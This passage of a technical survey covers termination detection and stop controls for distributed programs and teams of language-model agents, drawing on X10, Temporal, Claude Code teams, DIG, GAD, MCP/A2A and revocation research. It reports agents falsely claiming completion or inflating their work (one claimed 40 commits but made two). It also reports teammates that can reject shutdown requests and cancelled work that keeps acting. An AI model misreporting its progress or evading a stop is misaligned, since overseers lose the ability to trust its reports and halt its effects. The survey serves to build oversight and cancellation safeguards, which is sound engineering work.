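The totals are much higher than the 4% to 13% for one step mainly because the run was so short. Crash tolerance increased setup time from 1.72 seconds to between 2.41 and 10.01 seconds, which adds a lot to a seven-second run but very little to an hour-long one. Where the runtime kept its task record also made more difference than the third message did.

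Hamouda and Milthorpe found a serious bug in an earlier design that kept two copies of that record, in which the main copy forwarded each signal to a backup. If the main copy failed just after forwarding a signal, the task sent the signal to the backup again, so the backup counted it twice and could be wrong about when the work had ended. In their replacement design, each task reports to both copies directly, and each copy processes a signal once.

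X10 treats the loss of the process running the main program as unrecoverable, much as MapReduce treats the loss of its master.

### Structured concurrency

General-purpose languages have adopted a similar rule under the name structured concurrency. In *Notes on structured concurrency* (2018), the programmer Nathaniel J. Smith argued that most languages make it too easy to start background tasks. A function can return while a task it started is still running, and its caller can't find out without reading all the code involved. The caller may then close a file the task is still using. If the task fails, the error may go unnoticed.

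Smith's Python library, Trio, requires every background task to belong to a block called a nursery, and the program leaves the block only after all its tasks have ended. *Structured concurrency & Go* quotes the programmer Eric Niebler's general rule that child operations "are guaranteed to complete before their parents".

Java has developed its own version of structured concurrency over several years. The proposal by Bateman, Klang and Pressler describes it as treating related tasks in different threads as a single unit of work. InfoQ's *JEP 533 Tightens Exception Handling in Java's Structured Concurrency for JDK 27* (2026) reports that Java 27 has a seventh preview of the feature, with changes mostly to how errors leave a block. According to HappyCoders' *Structured Concurrency in Java 27 with StructuredTaskScope*, the feature will become final in Java 28 in March 2027.

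A runtime written this way could run A's loop in a block and start B inside it, so that A's function couldn't return before B finished. The guarantee covers only tasks that the program starts through the construct. If B asks an outside service to run a job, the block can end when the service accepts the request, before the job is done. The record of open tasks also exists only in the program's memory, so it is lost if the whole program crashes. X10's crash-tolerant versions and Temporal avoid this by storing the record elsewhere.

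### Idempotent steps

After a crash, the runtime may find that a step started but have no record that it finished. The step may have taken effect just before the crash, or it may have done nothing. Repeating it risks doing it twice, and skipping it risks leaving it undone. If the step is idempotent, the runtime can safely repeat it. In mathematical terms, a step $f$ that changes the state $x$ is idempotent if

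$$f(f(x)) = f(x).$$

Marking a file as reviewed is idempotent, but adding a comment to it is not. A common way to make such a step idempotent is to attach a unique key to the request, such as "review 12, file 7". The service stores the key with the comment. If it later receives a request with the same key, it returns the earlier result and adds nothing.

The service must check and store the key in one atomic step. Otherwise, two attempts running at the same time could both find the key missing and both add the comment. The key must also be the same in every attempt, so the runtime should create and save it before the first attempt. A key based on the comment's text would fail for a language model because a second attempt would probably word the comment differently.

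### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved state from which a program can restart. After a crash, the program has to repeat only the work done since the last checkpoint. In the LULESH test, the simulation saved its state every 10 steps. It crashed three times and repeated 5 steps each time, so it ran 75 steps to complete 60.

The best interval depends on how long saving takes and how often crashes occur. Suppose that each checkpoint takes $c$ seconds, crashes occur at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, and the program saves its state every $T$ seconds. On average a crash destroys half an interval of work, so the share of time lost is roughly

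$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda T}{2},$$

which is smallest when $T = \sqrt{2c/\lambda}$. If saving takes 2 seconds and a crash occurs every 10,000 seconds on average, the best interval is 200 seconds and the loss is about 2%. Agents usually justify more frequent checkpoints than this formula suggests, because repeating a model call costs money and may produce a different answer. Temporal's integration in effect saves a checkpoint after every model call.

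The program may also crash while saving a checkpoint. Grove and colleagues therefore have it keep two checkpoints, labeled red and black, and overwrite the older one. A `finish` block waits until every process has saved its part, and the program treats the new checkpoint as current only after that. If a process fails during the save, the previous checkpoint is still intact.

An agent's checkpoint has to include both its conversation and its files, saved as of the same moment. If the runtime restores the conversation from noon but leaves the files as they were at 12:10, the agent may apply the same edit twice. For a team, the agents' saved states also have to form a consistent snapshot.

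### Sagas and compensating actions

Sometimes a job fails halfway and can't continue. A database can cancel a short transaction as if it had never happened, but it usually does so by locking the data until the transaction ends, which is impractical for a job that lasts hours. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative in *Sagas* (1987). They divide a long job into a sequence of short transactions $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and give each one, except the last, a compensating transaction $C_i$ that undoes its effect. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes:

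$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n \qquad\text{or}\qquad T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1.$$

In the first case, the whole job succeeds. In the second, the system stops after step $j$ and compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Suppose an agent reserves a test server, opens a public issue and then finds it lacks permission to change the code. It would close the issue and then release the server.

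Compensation doesn't fully undo an action, since other people may have read the issue and acted on it before the agent closed it. Some actions, such as sending an email, can only be corrected afterward, so it makes sense to delay them until the steps most likely to fail have succeeded.

A compensating step can also be interrupted, so it should be idempotent too, and the runtime needs to retry it until it succeeds. The job hasn't ended until then. If a system marks the job as "failed" when step $j+1$ fails, an operator might shut everything down while the server is still reserved. The task record therefore needs a separate status for jobs that are still undoing their work.

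### Replay with language models

Replay requires a workflow to make the same requests in the same order each time it runs. In an example from Temporal's walkthrough, a workflow draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. The first time, it draws 84 and starts a timer. During replay it draws 14 and skips the timer, so its next request doesn't match the history. By default, Temporal keeps retrying without marking the workflow as failed, so the workflow stays open until a developer fixes the code.

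A language model called directly from workflow code would cause the same problem. In the first run, C's model might assign ten files to B, and during replay it might assign them to D. Running model calls as activities solves this for every answer the server has recorded, because replay reads the stored answer instead of calling the model again.

The difficulty remains for a call that fails before the server records its answer. Temporal describes the retry's answer as independently sampled, so it may differ from the first. Discarding the first answer is harmless if nobody has used it, but if the software was streaming it to a user, the user has already read part of it when the second begins. OpenAI's hosted tools, such as its code interpreter, run as part of the model call, so a retry can run them again with different input.

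Two recipients may also receive different answers to the same request. Dean and Ghemawat describe this problem for map tasks whose output varies between runs. If the master repeats such a task, one reduce task may use the first output and another the second, and the combined result may not match any single run of the program. In the file review, one worker might act on B's first list of bugs and another on the list from B's retry. The runtime can avoid this by saving one version of each answer before sending it to any recipient.

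Replay can also break if a developer edits the workflow code during a run, because the new code may make requests that don't match the old history. Temporal offers a versioning feature for this case. A changed prompt is less likely to cause a mismatch when model calls are activities, but the agent may then continue from answers that an older prompt produced.

Replay also preserves the model's mistakes. If B wrongly reported that it had read all ten files and the server recorded that answer, every replay will return the same answer. To get a different one, the runtime has to assign the files again as a new task with its own entry in the history.

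## Termination checks for teams of language-model agents

The classical detection algorithms work for a team of language-model agents only if the runtime checks directly whether each agent is passive instead of relying on the agent's report.

### What goes wrong when agents declare themselves passive

Suppose that in the file review B starts a search of its ten files as a background command and then writes "completed". The runtime marks B as passive because of that word. B has no unacknowledged messages, so the runtime acknowledges A's request and then C's, and C announces termination. Twenty seconds later the search ends and wakes B, which finds a bug and sends it to A. The termination algorithm worked correctly, but the runtime had wrongly marked B as passive while its search was still running.

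The opposite error occurs when B finishes its work but never writes "completed", so a runtime that waits for that word keeps the run open with nothing left to do. Most of the frameworks that Wang and colleagues surveyed can make both errors, because their normal stop signal comes from the model.

A finished agent may also become active again. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), a worker goes to sleep after returning its result, and any incoming message, such as a question about its work, can wake it. Agents in that system can also sleep until a separate computation ends, such as a program that watches a file for changes. Before the runtime declares the run finished, it has to close the watcher or count it as unfinished work.

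### What the runtime has to record

The runtime carries out every request that an agent makes, so it can record the following events without asking a model.

| Event | What to record | Possible error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The task, the sender and the worker, before the worker starts | C doesn't know that B exists |
| Message | Sending and receipt, as separate entries | A team with a request in transit looks idle |
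| Tool process | The start and end of each command, timer or outside job | B looks passive while a search can still wake it |
| Exit | When the worker's loop ended, and whether it finished, failed, hit a limit or was cancelled | A worker that was cut off looks finished |

*Quine* (2026) runs each agent as an ordinary operating-system process, which can start child processes and wait for them to exit. An agent whose context is full can replace itself with a fresh copy under the same process number, so its parent doesn't detect an exit. The operating system directly detects when a process exits, but the exit status code is still the agent's own report of how the work went.

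A process can wait only for its direct children. If C starts A and A starts B in the background, C's wait ends when A exits, even if B is still running. On Linux, a runtime can avoid this by putting the team in a control group, which keeps track of processes and their descendants on one machine.

### Runtimes that wait for idleness

Some agent software tests for something close to global termination. Microsoft's *Agent and Agent Runtime* describes a method in AutoGen's single-machine runtime, `stop_when_idle()`, that waits until there are no unprocessed messages and no agent is handling one. This check does not cover background commands that a tool has left running. Another method, `stop()`, returns immediately without cancelling work in progress, so agents may still be active afterward.

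Mastra's *Agent.streamUntilIdle()* documents a similar test for background tasks. Mastra now offers this test as an option of its `stream()` method. The runtime keeps the agent's response open until every background task from the run has completed, and it restarts the agent's loop after each one so the model can react to the result. Developers can also set an idle timeout, but tasks may still be running when it expires.

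The open-source scheduler Bernstein marks a task "done" when the agent reports completion, but "closed" only after a program has checked for concrete signs of completion, such as passing tests, and merged the work (*Deterministic vs. LLM-Based Orchestration*). A failed check reopens the task. A task with subtasks waits until they are all closed. If a worker stops sending heartbeats, its task becomes available again, with three retries by default.

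Bernstein's case against letting a model coordinate rests mainly on one 47-hour run, in which about 3 of 12 agents did real work and one claimed 40 code commits but had made two. The evidence comes from a developer's promotional account, which includes no measured run of Bernstein's own scheduler on the same tasks.

### Claude Code agent teams

Claude Code can coordinate a team of sessions, although the feature is experimental and off by default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead (the coordinator), teammates (the workers), a mailbox file for each agent and a shared task list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed. Teammates can't claim a task until the tasks it depends on are completed, and file locks prevent two teammates from claiming the same task.

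The runtime reports a message as sent only after writing it to the recipient's mailbox. When a teammate stops, the lead automatically receives an idle notice with the teammate's final answer, or with the error text if a failed model request ended the turn. An idle teammate is still running and can receive more work, even after the display has hidden it. The "completed" status on the task list is less reliable because teammates mark their own tasks.

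Developers can add checks through hooks, programs that the runtime runs at set moments. One runs when a teammate is about to go idle, and another when an agent marks a task as completed. If the program exits with code 2, the runtime keeps the teammate working or refuses the completion, and the agent receives feedback. In the file review, a completion hook could reject A's claim until all 40 files had entries in the findings.

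Anthropic lists several limits that affect termination:

- The lead may decide that the team is finished before all tasks are complete. The suggested remedy is for the user to tell it to keep going.
- Teammates sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as completed, which blocks any tasks that depend on them.
- A teammate can reject a shutdown request. One that accepts it first finishes its current model request or tool call.
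- Resuming a saved session doesn't restore teammates that ran inside the lead's process, and the lead may try to message them anyway.

The first two limits can cause premature and missing termination respectively.

Teammates can't create further teammates. If a teammate runs inside the lead's process, its own subagents run in the foreground, so A couldn't finish while its subagent B was still reading. This prevents the original failure in the file review, but a similar one remains possible. A could message an existing teammate, B, and ask it to read ten files without adding a task to the list. The list would then show A's task as completed and nothing for B, so C would have to read the list and also check that every teammate was idle.

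### The Dynamic Interaction Graph

Yang and colleagues designed the Dynamic Interaction Graph (DIG) for teams without fixed roles, in which any agent may divide the task, pass parts on or submit the final answer. The graph has two kinds of node. An event is a piece of work or a result that agents send one another, and an activation is a period of work by one agent. Arrows lead from each activation to the events it produced, and from each event to the activation it triggered. In the file review, C's request leads to an activation of A, which leads to the request for B and to A's report.

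An active agent can consume each event it has received, keep it for later, forward it or discard it, and DIG records the choice. Whenever an agent produces a new event, DIG checks the graph before delivering it. Four of the checks concern termination and stalled work.

| Fault | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination | An agent submits a final answer while an outstanding event has no path to it | Return the submission to that agent with details of the unresolved events |
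| Missing termination | No work is outstanding, but no final answer appears within a set time | Tell the agents that all the work is exhausted |
| Orphaned event | An event has no recipient for longer than a set time | Return it, with a status note, to the agent that produced it |
| Deadlock | Work is outstanding, but no agent becomes active within a set time | Send a new event to all agents |

If C submitted its answer while B was reading, the request to B would have no path to that answer. DIG would return the submission to C with a note about the ten files. The other three tests depend on time limits, so a slow agent could cause a false alarm, but here a false alarm only adds one extra message. The faults they detect can also occur when no agent is producing events, so the runtime needs a timer to check for them.

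The graph depends on how agents classify their events. If B reads four files, marks the request as consumed and sends A its findings, the request gains a path to the final answer and the early-termination test passes. DIG can show that an agent responded to each piece of work, but not that the agent completed it.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on artificial jobs with a measurable size. In the counting jobs, agents could process the parts in any order, while the research jobs had stages that depended on earlier ones. If a job has size $N$ and the submitted answer covers size $S$, the error is

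$$\left(1-\frac{\min(S,N)}{N}\right)+\frac{\max(S-N,0)}{N},$$

which adds the missing share to the redundant share. The table gives the mean error and standard deviation over 10 runs, the change in mean running time, and the p-value for a one-sided test of whether DIG reduced the error.

| Counting job | Error without DIG | Error with DIG | Time | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 equal agents, size 4,000 | 0.083 ± 0.118 | 0.025 ± 0.075 | −18% | 0.124 |
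| 4 equal agents, size 8,000 | 0.688 ± 0.084 | 0.588 ± 0.138 | +41% | 0.037 |
| 6 equal agents, size 6,000 | 0.100 ± 0.249 | 0.017 ± 0.050 | +13% | 0.271 |
| 6 equal agents, size 12,000 | 0.850 ± 0.033 | 0.775 ± 0.065 | +2% | 0.004 |
| 4 unequal agents, size 1,111 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.001 ± 0.003 | +6% | 0.864 |
| 4 unequal agents, size 2,222 | 0.735 ± 0.266 | 0.533 ± 0.357 | +30% | 0.038 |
| 6 unequal agents, size 111,111 | 0.100 ± 0.268 | 0.092 ± 0.209 | +38% | 0.867 |
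| 6 unequal agents, size 222,222 | 0.847 ± 0.279 | 0.568 ± 0.372 | +35% | 0.061 |

In the research jobs, the mean error fell by 44% for equal agents (from 0.50 ± 0.30 to 0.28 ± 0.28) and by 18% for unequal ones, but neither reduction was statistically significant.

The mean error fell in nine of the ten settings, but the spreads overlap heavily and only three reductions were significant at the 5% level. All three came from jobs twice as large as the team's combined capacity, where the error stayed above 0.5 even with DIG. Only one would remain significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons. The results suggest that the repairs help overloaded teams somewhat, but there are too few results to show a benefit for teams with a manageable job.

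The mean times can also be misleading. For equal agents on research jobs, the mean fell by 28% with DIG, yet in a statistical test, runs with DIG tended to take longer. A few very slow runs probably raised the mean for the runs without DIG, where the standard deviation (31.8) was larger than the mean (24.8).

In a demonstration with 20 agents and a counting job of size 100,000, the team produced no result within 120 seconds without DIG. With DIG, it gave a valid answer within 70 seconds, using 92 calls. DIG detected four early terminations, one missing termination, one orphaned event and eight cases of repeated work. The demonstration shows that the checks can operate on a larger team, but not how often they enable a failing team to finish.

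### Completion only after the root task passes

A controller can also require a check of the whole task before it declares completion. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, GAD. It starts with a single root task containing the user's original instruction. The agent working on a task can propose subtasks, each with its own goal and acceptance conditions, and must cite earlier steps that show why the subtasks are needed. The controller, a program that follows fixed rules and calls no model, rejects proposals that would exceed the budget or create circular dependencies between tasks.

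A task is ready, active, waiting or verified. If agent A split off ten files as a subtask, A's task would wait until the subtask was verified. A would then resume, combine the results and request verification of the whole task. Finishing subtasks never automatically completes the parent task.

Verification has two stages. The controller first runs any executable checks, such as tests. If they pass, a model with a fresh context reviews the evidence for each acceptance condition. If either stage fails, the agent receives feedback and continues. GAD declares completion only when the root task passes. It also stops when the budget runs out or when no task is ready and no agent is active, but it doesn't count either case as completion.

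The rule protects against C's mistake only if the controller has a record of all the work. A verified root task doesn't guarantee that every worker has stopped, because the published pseudocode ends the loop as soon as the root is verified. The controller waits for running agents only when the list of ready tasks is empty, before it treats the work as finished. A runtime that requires every worker to have stopped should therefore check separately for workers left over from an abandoned approach.

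With Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAD solved 71.9% of 89 terminal tasks, compared with 65.2% for the best other multi-agent system and 57.3% for the best single agent. On 51 difficult programming tasks it solved 66.7%, while the best single agent solved 64.7%, a difference of one task. Shen and colleagues found that removing either GAD's goal tracking or its collaboration features lowered the scores. They didn't remove the final verification alone, so the results don't show whether the completion rule contributed to the gains.

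The same model does the work and reviews it, so the reviewer may miss the same errors as the worker. The benchmark scores also don't show how often GAD verified a root task that the benchmark then rejected. An engineer would need that figure to judge GAD's completion claims.

### Protocols proved free of deadlock

Engineers can rule out some coordination failures before a run starts. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, offer a language for writing one workflow that covers the whole team. A message sequence chart shows each participant as a vertical line and each message as an arrow between lines. In a simplified form of the language, the file review looks like this:

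```
msg C(files) -> A(files)
act A: (mine, rest) = split(files)
msg A(rest) -> B(rest)
act A: r1 = review(mine)
act B: r2 = review(rest)
msg A(r1) -> C(r1)
msg B(r2) -> C(r2)
act C: report = combine(r1, r2)
```

The software derives a separate program for each agent from this text. C's program includes a step that receives B's findings, so C can't reach the last line without them.

One participant owns each branch or loop and decides which way it goes. The software adds control messages that tell the other participants the decision. Bollig and colleagues show why these messages are necessary with a loop in which A tosses a coin and B performs a step in every round. The loop ends after the round in which the coin comes up tails. Only A knows the result, so B can't learn that the loop has ended unless A sends a signal.

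The main guarantee is that every partial run of the derived programs can be extended to a complete one, so the team can never reach a state in which the remaining messages can't match up. This guarantee holds whatever text the models produce, and Bollig and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

The proof leaves out much of what an operator means by "finished":

- A loop may never end, because its owner may never choose to leave it.
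- A model or tool call may never return, and every agent that needs its result will then wait.
- The scheduler may never give an agent a turn, since the proof shows only that a way to finish exists.
- The output may be wrong.

In a small experiment, models wrote workflows for an arithmetic problem, and the software checked and ran them. All ten of GPT-4.1's workflows passed the checks on the first attempt and ran to the end, but only six gave the right answer. The other four misapplied a rule about division by zero.

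A workflow's list of participants is also fixed, so A can't add an unlisted worker partway through. A model can write a new workflow during a run, and the same guarantee covers it, but the participants still have to follow the new workflow.

### Stopping early by quorum

Sometimes a coordinator should stop before every worker has finished. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Aegean, a system in which several agents work on the same question. After each round, a leader sends the agents one another's answers and reasoning, and they revise their own. The leader accepts an answer once at least $\alpha$ agents have agreed on it for $\beta$ consecutive rounds. By default, there are three agents, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2.

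Two agents might agree on 17 in the first round and then switch to 13 after reading the third agent's reasoning. The second threshold prevents the leader from accepting 17. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 85% with $\beta = 1$ and about 98% with $\beta = 2$, and higher values took longer without improving accuracy.

Aegean was on average 1.2 to 20 times faster than a system that waited for all agents in every round, and its accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points lower. With commercial models, the average time on the school problems fell from 49.2 to 8.0 seconds.

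Ruan and colleagues also prove that successive answers never get worse, but the proof assumes that an agent's revised answer is at least as good as the best one it has read. This isn't always true in their own data, where Llama 3.1-8B scored 54.4% on a competition test after reading the work of DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 70%.

Once the leader accepts an answer, Aegean cancels the model calls still in progress and immediately frees their memory. This is reasonable when the workers are all doing the same task, as MapReduce's backup copies do. In the file review, each worker has different files, so stopping at a quorum of two out of three would leave some files unread.

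Cancelled workers also need their own status. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), the orchestrator can kill a worker's process and mark its subtask as cancelled. The subtask stays in the record for later inspection, and a placeholder replaces its result so that dependent tasks can continue. Unless the orchestrator also removes the dependency, the placeholder reaches the agent that writes the final answer. For a termination detector, a cancelled worker becomes passive when its process exits, which may be some time after the cancellation request.

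### A closing procedure for the file review

The following procedure is an illustration, not a published protocol. It assumes that one runtime starts all the agents, carries their messages and keeps the record described above. At 12:00, C's loop ends with the reply "The review is complete". The runtime holds back the reply and takes four steps.

1. It stops new assignments. Agents can finish their current work and send results, but if B asks for a helper, the runtime returns an error and B has to read the files itself.
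2. It reconciles the record by looking for any assignment, message or tool process that has a beginning but no end. It reads all the entries in one database transaction so that they describe the same moment.
3. It checks the lease of every worker that has no recorded exit.
4. It gives a verdict.

At 12:00 the record contains these entries:

| Entry | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| C's request to A, 40 files | sent 11:30 | received 11:30 |
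| A's request to B, ten files | sent 11:40 | received 11:40 |
| A's work | started 11:30 | loop exited 11:58 |
| A's report to C | sent 11:58 | received 11:58 |
| B's work | started 11:40 | none; lease valid until 12:00:20 |
| B's search command | started 11:59 | none |

B's work and its search command are open, and B's lease is valid. The check therefore finds that the review is still running, so the runtime keeps C's reply and waits. At 12:07 B sends its findings to A and exits. A wakes and forwards them to C, which writes a new reply, and the runtime discards the old one. When the runtime repeats the check at 12:09, every entry has an end, so the check finds that the work has ended.

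This verdict is safe if the runtime opens an entry before it starts a worker, starts a command or sends a message, and closes that entry only after observing the exit or receipt. Every active worker or command and every message in transit then has an open entry. If the agents run on several machines that keep separate records, the runtime needs one of the counting or snapshot methods to combine those records.

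*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes three verdicts, "quiescent", "not quiescent" and "indeterminate", the last of which covers missing evidence. A verdict of "not quiescent" requires sound evidence that something is still live, so a failure to prove that the work has ended isn't enough.

Suppose that B's server stops responding at 12:05 and B's lease lapses. The runtime has no record of B exiting and no sign that B is running, so the verdict is indeterminate. The runtime can block B's later writes with a fencing token and give the ten files to a new worker, D, as a replacement for B's assignment. If the user can't wait for D, the reply should state that 30 files have findings, ten don't, and B may still be running.

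The runtime should report the number of files with findings separately from the verdict, because B may exit normally without reading all ten of its files.

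## Effects that arrive after a task has been stopped

Suppose in the file review, B's last action before exiting at 12:07 is to ask a code-hosting service to post B's comments at 13:00. The tool call returns as soon as the service accepts the request. Unless the runtime also opens an entry for the scheduled job, at 12:09 every entry in its record has an end, and the closing procedure finds that the work has ended. If the user then cancels the review because it covered the wrong files, the comments may still appear at 13:00.

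By then every agent is passive and no message between agents is in transit. The pending comments exist only in the hosting service's schedule. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, by Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang, lists other things that can outlast every process in a team:

- a queued message, which a program elsewhere may take later;
- a webhook, a web address that a service calls when some event occurs;
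- a delegated credential, such as an access token that B passed to another program;
- a reservation, which another program can still turn into a purchase.

A runtime can treat its own timers as messages in transit, but it may not have access to an outside service's schedule.

### What a stop signal establishes

An operator who stops a task usually receives some confirmation. Each kind establishes something true, but less than the operator needs.

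| Confirmation | What it establishes | What can still act |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation receipt | The service received the request and may have tried to comply | Work under way, further tasks it started, and messages it passed on |
| Process exit | One process has ended | Jobs, queue entries and credentials that the process left elsewhere |
| Revoked token | The issuer no longer honors that token | Tokens derived from it, and requests that services have already accepted |
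| A service's report of no open work | That service's own list is empty | A message on its way from another service |

For example, revoking B's token at 12:10 does not affect the comments if the hosting service checked the token only when B scheduled them.

### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

Many agents reach outside services through two open standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for using tools and Agent2Agent (A2A) for delegating to other agents. Neither standard guarantees that a cancelled task stops.

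The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension for long-running work lets a server answer a tool call with a task identifier, which the client uses to check progress. Under the extension, the server must acknowledge a cancellation request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still be "working" after the acknowledgement, and it may end as "completed" if the work finishes first. The client may delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the request and doesn't have to check the status again, so it can follow the standard without ever learning whether the work stopped.

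Model Context Protocol's draft rules for ordinary requests are somewhat stronger. A server should stop processing a cancelled request, but it may ignore the cancellation notice if it can't cancel the request. When a request times out, the client should cancel it, stop waiting and ignore any response that arrives later. If the tool was posting a comment, the client may discard the only message confirming that the comment was posted.

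When a caller asks to cancel a task in A2A, the server attempts to do so, "but success is not guaranteed". It returns the task's updated state, or an error if the task has already finished. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, says the caller can see the task's state but not the remote agent's tools or plan. "Canceled" is therefore the remote agent's own report, and the caller can't check whether that agent's workers have stopped too.

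*Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls of current agent software, notes that A2A has no command to cancel all tasks at once. An operator has to list the tasks and cancel each one, and could miss any that an agent creates after the list is made.

Zhu and Wang consider these weak promises necessary, because remote work may already have passed a point of no return when the request arrives.

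### How often work outlives a cancellation

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls of six agent frameworks. Each test was a small program without a language model, in which a tool logged when its effect occurred. Khan cancelled the run while the tool was working and checked whether the effect occurred after the caller had seen the cancellation. A similar test used a timeout.

| Framework | Cancelled tool on a separate thread | Cancelled asynchronous tool | Tool that exceeded a timeout |
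|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | late effect | stopped | late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | late effect | no result | no late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | late effect | stopped | late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | late effect | stopped | no late effect |
| CrewAI | late effect | no result | effect occurred before a delayed error |
| LangGraph.js | not applicable | late effect | late effect |

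In all six frameworks, work continued after cancellation in at least one configuration. Whether it stopped depended on how the tool ran. Python can interrupt an asynchronous tool while it waits, but it can't forcibly stop a blocking call on another thread. JavaScript can't interrupt a promise, its standard form of asynchronous operation. A developer who rewrites a tool can therefore break cancellation without changing any stop setting.

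CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the effect occurred anyway. OpenAI's software does not allow its built-in timeout on a synchronous tool, so the developer at least learns of the problem in advance.

Khan also tested Temporal, which delivers cancellation notices through heartbeats. A blocking activity that sent heartbeats stopped when it was cancelled, but one that sent none still took effect afterward.

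The tests show that late effects can occur in each framework, but they don't measure what share of cancelled runs have them. In public issue trackers, Khan found two direct reports of cancelled work continuing, one about LangGraph and one about LlamaIndex. These don't give a rate either, because the total number of cancelled runs is unknown. The study's rate of 215 in 1,200 live runs is for a different fault, in which an action takes effect while the run is paused for a person's approval.

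Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must approve every effect before a tool performs it. After an operator cancels a run, SoundGate refuses all further requests from that run, including those from leftover threads. In tests on the six frameworks, it blocked every violation when the tools submitted their effects to it. Khan also configured the operating system to refuse network connections to anything except SoundGate, so a tool that a developer forgets to connect fails with an error. SoundGate can't withdraw a job that an outside service has already accepted, such as B's scheduled comments.

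### Retiring one source of authority

Zhu and Wang's September 2026 paper proposes a method for stopping work across several services. An original grant of authority, such as the user's permission to run the file review, is called a *root*, and each root has a version number called an epoch. The aim is *root-scoped quiescence*, a state in which no service can accept a new effect under the retired epoch and the services have accounted for the relevant effects they accepted earlier.

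The method has five steps. Suppose the review runs under epoch 4.

1. **Retire the authority.** A central ledger retires epoch 4 and moves to epoch 5 in one atomic step. The same step fixes the list of services involved and the list of handovers between them.
2. **Block new grants.** The ledger refuses to issue, extend or delegate any permission under epoch 4.
3. **Place a barrier at each service.** Every service that can accept an effect starts to reject requests under epoch 4, much as storage rejects an old fencing token.
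4. **Account for every handover.** Each transfer of work between services has a unique identifier, a record of its sending and exactly one final outcome. The recipient accepted it into a named job, a barrier rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
5. **Combine signed local certificates.** Each service signs a statement of its barrier, the effects it accepted and any work still open. A verifier combines these statements if they all refer to the same retirement.

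The barriers can't all be installed at the moment an epoch is retired. Suppose the ledger retires epoch 4 at 12:10:00 and the hosting service installs its barrier at 12:10:05. A delayed request to post a comment arrives at 12:10:02, and the service accepts it. After installing the barrier, the service must issue a receipt showing that it accepted the comment before the barrier was in place. It rejects a similar request that arrives at 12:10:06. Only the order of events in the service's own log matters, so the method doesn't have to compare clocks on different machines.

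Whether the comments due at 13:00 appear depends on when the hosting service last checks permissions. If it checks again before posting, the barrier stops them. If it checked only when B scheduled them, they count as accepted before the barrier. The service must then list them in a receipt, but they will still appear at 13:00, after the verifier has issued a valid certificate. A user who wants to prevent them must ask the service to delete the job.

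Step 4 catches any message that is still passing between two services when both report no open work. If $T$ is the fixed list of handovers, the verifier requires

$$\{\text{handovers sent}\} = T = \{\text{handovers with a final outcome}\}.$$

It matches identifiers because totals alone can balance by accident, as they did in the earlier poll of A and B.

### A worker with two sources of authority

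Zhu and Wang motivate the method with the example of a worker that serves two roots, called here Ana's permission and Ben's permission. Under Ana's permission, the team puts a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. Ana then stops her task. The controller receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the token that started the work and detects that the local process has exited.

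All three confirmations are accurate, but the message is still in the queue. The shared worker can turn Ana's reservation into a purchase when it takes that message.

Shutting down everything that descends from Ana's permission would stop the worker, but it would also interrupt legitimate work for Ben. If the worker is left running, it could use Ben's permission to complete Ana's purchase, which Zhu and Wang call laundering of authority.

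Their solution is to record, for each piece of work, every minimal set of permissions that would be sufficient, along with the set actually in use. Two cases look similar but have different consequences:

$$\{\{\text{Ana}\}, \{\text{Ben}\}\} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \{\{\text{Ana}, \text{Ben}\}\}.$$

On the left, either Ana's or Ben's permission is enough. Work that was using Ana's can continue under Ben's, but only after a new authorization check and an atomic switch. The operation must stay the same, its permitted effects can't grow, and the switch produces a receipt that works only once. On the right, the work needs both permissions, so it can't continue once Ana's is gone.

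The reservation in the example depends only on Ana's permission, so the outside service's barrier rejects the purchase while the worker continues with Ben's tasks.

### Three verdicts and the problem with timeouts

The verifier considers the possible verdicts in a fixed order:

1. It returns *not quiescent* if sound evidence shows a remaining obstacle, such as a live job under the old epoch, an effect accepted after a barrier, or a handover that has no outcome.
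2. Otherwise, it returns *indeterminate* if any evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.
3. It returns *quiescent* only if every service on the list has a barrier and a valid certificate, and every handover has an outcome.

The order preserves what the operator already knows. If one service still has a live job and another is unreachable, the verdict is "not quiescent", and the operator can start with the live job.

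A timeout never changes the verdict to "quiescent", because a silent service, like a silent worker, may or may not have finished. If the service offers no way to list its jobs, block them or confirm that they have ended, a delayed callback could still make a purchase next week.

If a service is known to enforce a permission's 12:30 expiry and its clock is reliable, the passing of 12:30 is evidence that the permission can no longer authorize requests. Jobs the service accepted earlier must still be accounted for separately.

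Because of this strictness, a service that stays unreachable can block the certificate forever. An operator can isolate the service or escalate the problem, but can't treat the missing answer as a success.

### The tests and their limits

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the system and ran 17 cases with outcomes they had registered in advance. All 17 came out as expected. The most informative cases used a worker that had already scheduled an effect before anyone tried to stop it:

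| Action taken | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Authority retired, no barrier at the service | 1 of 1 |
| Authority retired and barrier installed | 0 of 2 |

The barrier also rejected the effect after a restart, and when the effect came from a process that had opened the ledger before the retirement. These comparisons show that the barrier is the part that stops a late effect.

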